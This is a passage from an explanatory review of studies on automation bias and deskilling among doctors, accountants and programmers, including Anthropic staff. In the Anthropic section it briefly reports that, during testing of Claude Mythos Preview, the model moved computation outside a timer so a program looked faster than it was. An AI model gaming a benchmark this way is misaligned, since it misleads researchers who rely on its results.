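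Newer models seem less prone to this. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 published hospital cases to eight models in 21 configurations. Each model analysed the case alone, then with an expert's notes, then with notes from a simulated doctor who had missed the correct diagnosis. The misleading notes lowered the rate at which models listed the correct diagnosis by 5.4 percentage points on average. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely changed. Expert notes raised the average rate by 20.4 points, but they contained the correct diagnosis, so some of that improvement was copying.

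GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the misleading doctor's next steps that reviewers had rated as potentially fatal, and Gemini 3 Pro, on its highest reasoning setting, repeated 11%. Lopez and colleagues tried telling three models that the doctor was unsure, and all three recovered the lost accuracy. A simpler precaution would be for the doctor to write down her answer and withhold it until the model has given its own, but Everett and colleagues did not test that arrangement.

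Even an independent model can sway a doctor who has already committed to a diagnosis. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested a medical AI agent called PULSE on 82 difficult hormone-disorder cases. Five junior specialists diagnosed every case alone, then read PULSE's answers and revised their own. Three other specialists and three trainees saw PULSE's answers alongside the cases from the start.

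The two groups of specialists had similar accuracy, at 48% to 56% for those who answered first and 45% to 60% for those who had PULSE from the start. But the final diagnoses of those who answered first were much closer to PULSE's, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.88, compared with 0.29 to 0.60 for the specialists who had it throughout. If seeing the AI's suggestions first had anchored doctors to them, the opposite should have happened. One possible reason is that a doctor who already has an answer compares it with the AI's and picks one, while a doctor who has the AI's suggestions from the start may use them to reach a third answer. The groups were very small and the researchers did not assign people to them at random, so the difference may lie in the doctors themselves.

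A system can also comment on the doctor's work instead of offering a diagnosis. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that reviewed what clinicians in working clinics had entered and showed a red alert for a serious problem. Over time, fewer visits triggered a red alert at the first check, before the clinician had received any help with that patient. The researchers took this as a sign that clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes. Clinicians might also have learned what the tool looked for, but the result is a rare hint that AI assistance can improve the work people do before they receive it.

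### Planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of how doctors respond to bad advice from a chatbot. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences and several hospitals gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each case came with a recommendation from GPT-4o that the doctor could consult or ignore. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

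*Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), the trial's registration, describes a scoring scheme much like the one Goh's team used. Doctors who received advice with no planted errors averaged 84.9%, and those who received three flawed recommendations averaged 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The flawed advice also reduced the share of cases in which the doctor's first-choice diagnosis was right, from 90.5% to 76.1%.

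The 14-point loss is an average over all six cases, but only three of them contained errors. If the whole loss fell on those three, it was twice as large there, or about 28 points per case. It may have been larger among doctors who read the bad advice. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so if the other 30% lost nothing, those who consulted it lost about 40 points on each flawed case. The average loss on the flawed cases could also be lower than 28 points, because a doctor who noticed one error might have distrusted sound advice on another case and lost points there.

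The trial shows that a chatbot's errors can still mislead doctors who have had 20 hours of training. It cannot show whether the training helped, since every doctor had it, or whether AI assistance does more good than harm overall, since both groups had AI advice. The 28 points are the difference between scores with bad advice and scores with good advice, whereas over-reliance means doing worse than one would have done alone. Doctors who were shown planted errors may still have scored as high as they would have without the chatbot.

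The earlier trial in Pakistan had a group without AI, which averaged 42.6%. In Qazi's trial, doctors given flawed advice averaged about 62% on the cases where the advice was flawed, before adjustment and assuming both groups did equally well on the other cases. This doesn't show that bad advice is better than none, because scores in the two trials aren't directly comparable. Doctors with ordinary AI advice scored 71.4% in the earlier trial and 84.9% in Qazi's, so differences in cases, grading or participants changed scores by about as much as the planted errors did.

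Half of the advice in this trial was wrong, far more than a doctor would see in practice. If one recommendation in 20 were wrong and each error lowered performance by 28 points, average performance would fall by only 1.4 points, which a clinic tracking that average would probably not notice.

A comparison with unaided doctors also matters because people and AI sometimes independently make the same mistake. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a way to measure this. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients while an AI listened. In some consultations the doctor could see the AI's suggestions, and in the rest it ran in the background. The doctors included the correct diagnosis among up to three answers in 74.6% of consultations with visible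 suggestions and 62.3% of those without.

When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of the consultations where the doctor could see the suggestion and 38.8% of those where the doctor could not. So around two thirds of the apparent acceptance would have happened anyway. The remaining 17 percentage points may reflect automation bias, but with so few consultations the difference was not statistically significant.

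### Why wrong advice can look well supported

Chatbots increasingly cite sources, partly so users can check their answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied what doctors do with those citations. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 questions. After each answer, they saw the response of a system called CORA, along with the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's response, then gave a final answer.

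The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they consulted CORA. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the questions a second time, since no group reconsidered its answers without CORA.

The citations seemed to affect how doctors handled good and bad advice alike.

| | No citation seemed supportive | At least one citation seemed supportive |
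|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor adopted its answer | 34% (17 of 50) | 77% (93 of 121) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept own answer | 92% (23 of 25) | 35% (8 of 23) |

A passage can be about the right disease or drug without showing that the answer is correct. Doctors who took such a passage as support usually switched from a right answer to a wrong one. They had recorded their own opinion just before, so answering first gave them little protection in these cases.

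The bottom row rests on just 48 decisions. The doctors also rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those already inclined to accept the answer may have judged its sources more generously. High ratings would then be a result of persuasion rather than its cause. To separate these explanations, Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that varies citation quality independently of whether the answer is right.

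Fluent writing might mislead people in a similar way, by making an answer sound more certain than it is. Sánchez considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

### A traffic light from three other models

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested whether another system could help doctors tell which recommendations to doubt. Seventy-two doctors with AI training judged six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations again contained deliberate errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average of scores from three language models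 from different families.

The doctors with these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole benefit came from the three flawed cases, scores on each rose by about 15 points. That might be roughly half the drop that the planted errors caused in the first trial, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different doctors.

The cues could have worked in two ways. A red light might have helped doctors use their own judgment by sending them back to the case, where they found the error themselves. Or doctors might have discarded advice marked red and accepted advice marked green without looking any harder at either, which would mean they had moved their trust from ChatGPT to the three models that rated it.

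Average scores cannot distinguish between these explanations. Suppose doctors catch 40 of every 100 errors without a traffic light, and the rating models flag 80. Doctors who just follow the colours catch those 80. Doctors who act on every red light but still check green recommendations as carefully as before also catch 40% of the remaining 20, for a total of 88. Both groups catch at least twice as many errors as they did without the light, and they differ only on the 20 that the rating models missed.

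A green light could do harm on those missed errors. The doctors in Chanda's study gave up right answers much more readily when a citation seemed to support the wrong one, and a green light might reassure people in the same way. The trial may also have made the rating models' task easier than it would be in practice. Other models may easily notice an error that a researcher has inserted, but they might make the same mistakes that ChatGPT makes on its own, especially if they learned from similar text.

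Following the colours could still be sensible if the rating models spot errors more reliably than the doctors do, since a corrected diagnosis helps the patient whoever noticed the problem. But the doctor's approval would then add little to the models' ratings, and a hospital that counted it as an independent check would overestimate its safeguards. Showing people evidence without a verdict, as a Google DeepMind team did with fact-checkers, leaves more of the decision to them.

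Separate scores for the flawed and sound cases would narrow the possible explanations. If the cues merely made doctors more suspicious, their scores on the sound cases should have fallen. A better test would include some misleading lights, green on bad advice and red on good, and count how often doctors overruled them. The researchers could then remove the lights and see how many errors the same doctors caught.

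## Endoscopists after the AI is switched off

Researchers have rarely measured how well doctors perform after the AI they had been using is taken away. The best-known attempt is a Polish study of colonoscopy, a procedure in which doctors look for growths that are easy to count.

### What the detection rate measures

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then withdraws it slowly while inspecting the lining. The doctor is mainly looking for *adenomas*, benign growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors usually remove any they find, so a careful examination can prevent cancer as well as detect it. AI software draws a box on the live video around anything that looks like a polyp, the general name for such growths.

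The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors who see similar patients should find adenomas about equally often, so a low rate suggests that a doctor is missing some. Misses can't be counted directly, because nobody knows how many adenomas a patient has. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) cites guidelines that set a minimum rate of 25%, and an estimate that a single colonoscopy misses about 26% of adenomas.

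Patients of doctors with higher detection rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AGA's *Late post-colonoscopy cancers tied to detection rate* describes a Dutch study with ten years of follow-up in which this held even for cancers diagnosed more than four years after the examination. Doctors had often assumed that those cancers grew from new polyps rather than missed ones.

A doctor's adenoma detection rate may be a weaker predictor of bowel cancer when AI has raised the rate. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, argue that the rate probably predicts cancer because it reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel. AI mostly adds tiny adenomas that were already in view, and finding those may prevent few cancers. According to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial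 has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

### The Polish study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 as part of a larger trial. The software then switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with examinations done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, while doctors were getting used to the software.

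The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average.

| Examinations | Number | With an adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The main comparison is between the first two rows, which cover 1,443 examinations without AI. Adenoma detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times their earlier level (interval 0.53 to 0.89).

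Rates fell at all four centres, but by widely varying amounts. The rate among the five female doctors dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two thirds of the overall fall. Among the 14 men it went from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance. Rates also fell furthest at centres that started high. Budzyń and colleagues note that this may be regression to the mean, in which unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why the best performers' rates fell most, but it explains the overall fall less well, because some doctors should have started with unusually low rates and improved afterwards.

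### What else could have lowered detection

The third row of the table shows that the doctors found adenomas less often even with the AI on than they had before it arrived, although this difference could be chance (adjusted odds ratio 0.80, interval 0.63 to 1.02). A simple account of deskilling doesn't predict such a drop. If the doctors had only come to depend on the AI, they should have done worse without it but as well as before with it.

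The shortfall looks larger when compared with the improvement expected from the software. In a randomised trial, the same product raised detection by about 20% in relative terms, so doctors whose own skill was unchanged should have reached a detection rate of about 34% on days when the AI was on, rather than 25%.

The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. If that lowered every rate by about a fifth, detection would be about 22% without AI and 27% with it, close to the observed rates. Or the doctors may have become less thorough in all procedures, with or without AI. Software can only mark what the camera shows, so a doctor who withdraws the tube too quickly will miss adenomas even with the AI on. The detection rate with AI fits either explanation, so it weakens the case for deskilling without refuting it.

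Workload is another possible explanation. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that doctors may have been more tired or had less time. But these figures cover only diagnostic examinations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than the number of diagnostic examinations.

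The suspension makes it more plausible that the mix of patients changed. The later patients were slightly younger, which tends to lower detection, but more of them were men, which tends to raise it. The researchers adjusted for both, though they used only two age groups, under 60 and 60 or over. They did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

One result is weak evidence against the explanation that the later patients were healthier. Doctors found *advanced adenomas*, which are larger or more abnormal, at almost the same rate in both periods, about 0.06 per examination. Healthier patients should have had fewer of those too. But doctors found only about 50 of these growths in the first period and 40 in the second, too few to settle the question.

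If deskilling is real, it also affects how to read trials of AI in colonoscopy, which usually compare examinations with and without AI over the same period. In Poland, that comparison makes the AI look helpful, since the rate was 25.3% with it and 22.4% without it. But both rates are lower than the rate before the AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may have exaggerated the benefit because their unaided doctors were already doing worse than usual.

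### Lost skill or lost attention

Three months of using the AI seems too short a time for a doctor with 28 years' experience to forget what an adenoma looks like. The study counted 734 AI-assisted examinations, or about 39 per doctor, though the doctors also used the AI in some examinations that the study left out. Osmani also doubts that the doctors lost their skill so quickly, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead.

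Eye-tracking offers some support for this. In a letter about the study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the image when AI was helping. They think doctors may start looking for the software's boxes rather than for polyps. If this habit persists when the AI is off, a doctor could miss an adenoma they would recognise at once if someone pointed to it.

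Another letter interprets the change more favourably. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call it "skill reallocation" in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a reply with the same title as the original study. When a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole lining. This is possible, but the original study did not measure whether anything else improved, and detection with the AI on gives no sign that it did.

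van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the AI off. The first would help to reveal a problem, but the Polish data give some reason to doubt that the second is enough. The doctors worked without AI in 47% of the examinations counted after its introduction. If their skills did decline, they declined despite a great deal of unaided practice.

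In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call the study hypothesis-generating and say that better trials must establish whether the effect is real. They also agree with Levartovsky and Kopylov that the loss might be larger for sessile serrated lesions, precancerous growths that look quite different from ordinary adenomas. The study's detection rate did not include these lesions.

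Several kinds of data could separate the explanations.

| Evidence | Lost skill | Lost attention | Different patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors search recorded clips for adenomas under test conditions | Worse than before | As good as before | As good as before |
| Inspection time and eye movements with the AI off | Little change | Shorter or narrower search | Little change |
| Timing | Gradual decline, slow recovery | Quick decline, quick recovery | Follows the change in patients |
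| Similar centres that never adopted AI | No decline | No decline | Same decline if their patients changed too |

The Polish researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Recordings would also help, because a second expert could check whether missed adenomas had appeared on the screen. If they had, the doctor failed to notice or recognise them, and if not, the problem was how the doctor moved the camera. The cause also affects the remedy, since a reminder to look carefully may restore attention but won't restore a lost skill.

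### Two studies that found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

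| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was switched off. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times their original level (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That interval excludes a loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but a smaller loss is still possible. These doctors had each performed about 180 AI-assisted examinations, far more than the Polish average, so if skill fades with exposure to AI, theirs should have faded more.

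Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing may explain the difference. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Doctors' attention might lapse only while they are used to having the AI, and recover afterward.

The Norwegian result has other possible explanations. AI did not improve the experienced doctors' detection, so they may have mostly ignored it and never come to rely on it. The measure also left out polyps smaller than 5 mm, where a lapse might be most likely to show. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The inexperienced doctors as a group were also gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill caused by the AI.

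A Japanese study makes timing a less convincing explanation. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed one hospital for three years after it installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms (*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*). As in Poland, the doctors worked both with and without AI over the same period. The study covered 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). In examinations without AI, doctors who started with detection rates of at least 25% continued to improve, while the others showed no significant change. Pedersen and colleagues point out that ordinary experience could mask some deskilling over three years, but there was no sign of a fall like Poland's.

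Henry and East raise a different concern about the same data. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the examinations without AI and only 16 in an equal number with it. Henry and East suggest that the boxes may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team answers that the numbers were small and that doctors would be unlikely to overlook these cancers, which averaged about 2 cm across. The team concludes that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the researchers had not measured.

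The evidence for deskilling among experienced endoscopists therefore rests mainly on one before-and-after study, and two later ones don't support it. Sánchez treats the Polish result as an early signal rather than a demonstration. News coverage has sometimes been more confident. According to the subheading of Lenharo (2026), *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reliance on AI "degrades the abilities of physicians and software engineers". The article also cites a survey in which 77% of American physicians said they were worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI, though this doesn't show whether the worry is justified.

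### Doctors who learn with AI

Trainees face a different risk from experienced doctors because they may never develop the skill in the first place. An editorial described in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warns that trainees could come to rely on AI, hiding gaps in their skills until it is taken away. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and finds that less experienced doctors detect more adenomas with AI. It names how well they later perform without AI as the priority for future research. Researchers have directly tested later unaided performance among programmers learning to code.

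The closest study in colonoscopy points to a benefit. Orzeszko and colleagues compared three Polish doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. Training required at least 500 supervised colonoscopies, and the study examined each doctor's first 1,000 unaided procedures after that. Those trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others, and sessile lesions in 12.5%, compared with 7.1%. They also seemed to inspect the bowel for about a minute longer, though data on inspection time were missing for 38% of patients. The researchers suggest that frequent alerts during training had taught the AI-trained doctors to look more carefully.

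These differences are less certain than the 6,000 patients make them look, because the comparison is between two groups of three doctors, who were not assigned to their training at random. Orzeszko and colleagues cite detection rates of 14% to 36% among trainees generally, so a five-point gap could easily reflect which doctors happened to be in each group.

In a radiology study, *Upskilling or deskilling?*, Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025) asked eight Italian residents, four in their first year of training and four in their third, to score lung damage from COVID-19 on 150 chest X-rays. The scale ran from 0 to 18. The residents scored 50 images without AI, 50 with AI available on request and 50 with its scores always visible. When AI was optional, they requested it 70% of the time. Their errors fell significantly with AI, and a measure of agreement between residents rose from 0.67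 without it to 0.81 when its scores were always visible.

The residents handled the AI's large errors better than its moderate ones. When its score was more than two points off, their own errors at first grew at about the same rate as the AI's, but they levelled off once the AI was wrong by more than three points. A very wrong score may have been implausible enough to make the residents look again.

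The study by Savardi and colleagues provides useful evidence about over-reliance but little about deskilling. They used "deskilling" to mean failing to resist the AI's errors while it was on. They did not test the residents without AI after a period of using it, so we can't tell from the study whether the residents had learned from it or become dependent on it.

Other studies have tested learners after AI-based teaching. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a review, describes an experiment in which 12 residents learned to read breast ultrasound scans. Those who learned with computer-aided diagnosis averaged 52 points afterwards, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. Each group had only about four people. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, another review, reports that one group of medical students became better at spotting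 hip fractures after training on 100 cases with AI, while another group, which trained on only 15 chest X-rays, did no better than a control group.

These tools were meant to teach, which may matter more than their use of AI. Residents who commit to an answer before seeing the computer's get feedback on every case, while those who see the computer's answer first get less practice at forming their own.

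### When the system goes away

Losing a skill does little harm if nobody needs it again. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. He says that 15 or 20 years later, better technology lets them deal with many of those complications without opening it.

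A Finnish IT services company fared worse when it dropped a program its accountants had used for over a decade. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) examines what happened to the accountants. The program calculated how much value equipment and other assets lost each year, using different rules for the company's accounts and its tax returns. It was conventional software, not modern AI, and its users considered it almost faultless. In 2015, the firm replaced it with a general accounting system that left much of this work to people.

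The accountants could not say exactly what the new system needed to do, because they no longer knew everything the old one had done. The firm left out one function because it thought the function was a luxury. But that function had handled a required adjustment, and the accountants eventually discovered that nobody had made it for two years.

One accountant had done this work by hand before the program arrived and had forgotten how. Another had never learned it, and explained that "you don't really start getting to the bottom" of such things when a program already handles them. The first is deskilling and the second is failure to acquire a skill, but nobody noticed either while the program was running. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a later case study, describes how this can get worse over time. People who trust a system pay less attention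 to what it does and to whether its output is right, which makes them depend on it more.

The 2018 account relies on the recollections of only three people who had used both systems, and no one had tested their skills beforehand. It does suggest that people may forget that a task exists as well as how to do it, which a detection rate can't measure. They may then not know what to check.

The accountants recovered by studying the regulations, working backwards from the old program's reports, writing manuals together, taking courses and hiring the program's maker as a consultant for the hardest cases. Their manager found the extra work frustrating but saw one advantage: the staff could again judge whether a number made sense.

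## Programmers and Anthropic's own staff

Much alignment research consists of experiments written in code, and a fault in the code can create a false result or hide a real one. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, met both problems while testing Claude Mythos Preview. It described them in April 2026 in the model's system card, its report on the model's abilities and risks. In a test of how much the model could speed up a training program, the model moved the real computation into a function that ran outside the timer, so the program looked far faster than it was. A bug in the testing software also limited every model to 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of working memory, which could have made models that can use a million look weaker than they were.

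Neither fault makes a program crash, so people find them only by checking where the number came from. Anthropic found both, discarded the rigged runs and repeated the tests that the bug might have affected. A researcher who couldn't or didn't read the code would have reported the wrong result.

### Learning a new tool with an AI at hand

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how much programmers learn from a task when an AI helps them do it. Both ran the study at Anthropic, Shen as a research fellow. They recruited 52 people, mostly professional or freelance programmers, who programmed in Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant built on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution on request. Both groups had written instructions and could search the web.

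The participants had 35 minutes to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and then a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Afterwards, everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI on the ideas behind Trio, what a given piece of code does, and debugging.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. This is about three quarters of the typical spread of scores and unlikely to be chance (p = 0.01). The AI group finished in about 23 minutes on average, compared with 25 for the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. However, four of the 26 people without AI failed to finish the second task, while everyone with AI finished it.

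The gap was widest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the people without AI got more practice debugging. They hit a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and more of their errors could be fixed only by understanding how Trio works. Debugging is also the part of the quiz closest to the judgment alignment researchers need. But Shen and Tamkin had not preregistered the breakdown by question type, and with 14 questions on the quiz, each type had only a few.

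Nobody knew Trio beforehand, so this is a failure to acquire a skill rather than deskilling. It wasn't limited to beginners, since people without AI scored higher on average at every level of programming experience.

### Who learned and who didn't

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
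|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to find errors or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

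Weighted by group size, the first three groups averaged 33% and the last three averaged 69%, slightly above the people who had no AI. On these numbers, the half of AI users in the first three groups accounted for the entire loss in learning.

The trial doesn't establish that researchers can use AI freely so long as they ask it to explain itself, because participants chose their own way of working. Someone curious enough to ask how Trio works might have scored well under any conditions, and someone who was already lost might have been more likely to paste in an error message and rely on the AI to fix it. The groups are also tiny, and the best score in the table, 86%, is the average of two people.

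Other features of the trial affect how widely its results apply. It lasted about an hour, participants earned a flat fee, and they had no reason to remember Trio afterwards. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with agents, because the user has even less to do. The quiz did not ask participants to find faults in the code the assistant had just written for them. It is reasonable to infer that people who learn less about a library will later miss more of an AI's mistakes in code that uses it, but the trial did not test this.

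### Giving up sooner

In a larger set of experiments, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether people try less hard once the AI is gone. For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, they recruited 1,222 Americans online. Participants in the first experiment worked through 12 fraction problems. A fairly hard one was (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. A randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given it every solution, so participants could get one just by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. The other two experiments had the same structure, one using fractions again and the other using questions from a reading test.

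| Final three problems | People analysed | Solved: had AI / never had AI | Skipped: had AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one for skipping in the second experiment. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping a problem as a sign of giving up.

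The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues dropped participants who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but a weak participant with the AI could pass by copying its answers. They lost 43 of the 163 people in the group without AI and only six of the 191 with it, which left the group without AI stronger. For the second experiment, they screened people with a short test before introducing the AI and lost similar shares of both groups. The gap in solved problems was then six percentage points, down from 17 in the first experiment, and six is the better estimate for fractions because the groups were more comparable.

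As in the Trio trial, the people who had the AI do the work did worst. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the AI. But the 12% who said they had ignored it solved 89%, well above the group without AI. The AI sidebar can't have made people who didn't use it better at fractions, so these groups must have differed in ability or effort to begin with, even though they scored similarly on the three easy screening problems.

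If the effect is real, it is more likely a change in effort than a loss of skill, because people don't forget how to multiply fractions in fifteen minutes. In that respect it would resemble the lapse of attention that might explain the Polish colonoscopy results. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so ordinary work starts to feel slow.

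That would matter a lot for checking research, where the reviewer often has to keep investigating a number that looks slightly odd until she knows why. It is hard to say whether the effect carries over to that work, because the participants were earning about three dollars for a task they had no stake in. The researchers also tested them within minutes of removing the AI, and the effect may be gone an hour later. The AI in these experiments was always right, so they provide no evidence about how well people catch its errors.

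### Inside Anthropic

The staff of an AI company are much more like alignment researchers, and some of them do alignment research. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025). It also analysed 200,000 transcripts of staff working with Claude Code, its coding agent, from February and August of that year.

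The respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier, and estimated that it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%. They estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have been done. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. Some may have taken the phrase to mean work that needs no checking, and others work that needs only a glance. They explained that they went back and forth with Claude and checked its output, especially when the work was complex or the stakes were high.

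In the transcripts, people stepped in less often over the six months. The longest run of actions that Claude took without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2 per transcript, and the number of user messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Design and planning, which staff said they mostly kept for themselves, rose from 1.0% to 9.9% of requests. Fewer messages don't prove that engineers checked less, since they can read the finished code without sending a message, but they had more to read each time they checked.

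In the interviews, people said they gave Claude work that was boring, easy to verify or unimportant. One said that "throwaway debug[ging] or research code" goes straight to Claude. This makes sense at a company that sells software, because no customer will run the research code. But in an alignment experiment, such code may produce the number that the conclusion depends on.

### The paradox of supervision

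Several employees raised a worry that Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". Using Claude well means supervising it, which takes the coding skills that may fade when Claude does the coding. One employee worried about this more than about losing skills for their own sake, because fading skills would make it harder to use AI safely on work that mattered. A security engineer described one of Claude's solutions as "really smart in the dangerous way", like an idea from a gifted junior colleague, with a flaw that only someone experienced would recognise.

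The worried employees described how they think the loss happens. Someone who tracks down a hard bug by hand reads a lot of irrelevant documentation and code, and learns how the system works along the way. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the programmer skips that reading. One employee used to try every setting of a new tool and could later recall them in conversation, but now has to ask the AI. A senior engineer felt fairly safe, having learned to program "the hard way", but thought a beginner would need a lot of deliberate effort to keep improving. Some employees occasionally solve a problem without Claude to stay in practice.

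Other employees reported the opposite. One said that being able to try out ideas quickly "has accelerated my learning in some areas", and that the AI still made them think problems through carefully. Engineers who had worked only on the backend were now building interfaces, and others had taken on databases they would once have been scared to touch. Work that used to take a couple of weeks of building and meetings could take a couple of hours, so people found out sooner whether an idea was any good. One said Claude helped them persist with tasks they would previously have abandoned immediately, the reverse of what Liu and colleagues found. A senior engineer was sad to get fewer questions from junior staff, but thought they got better answers from Claude and learned faster.

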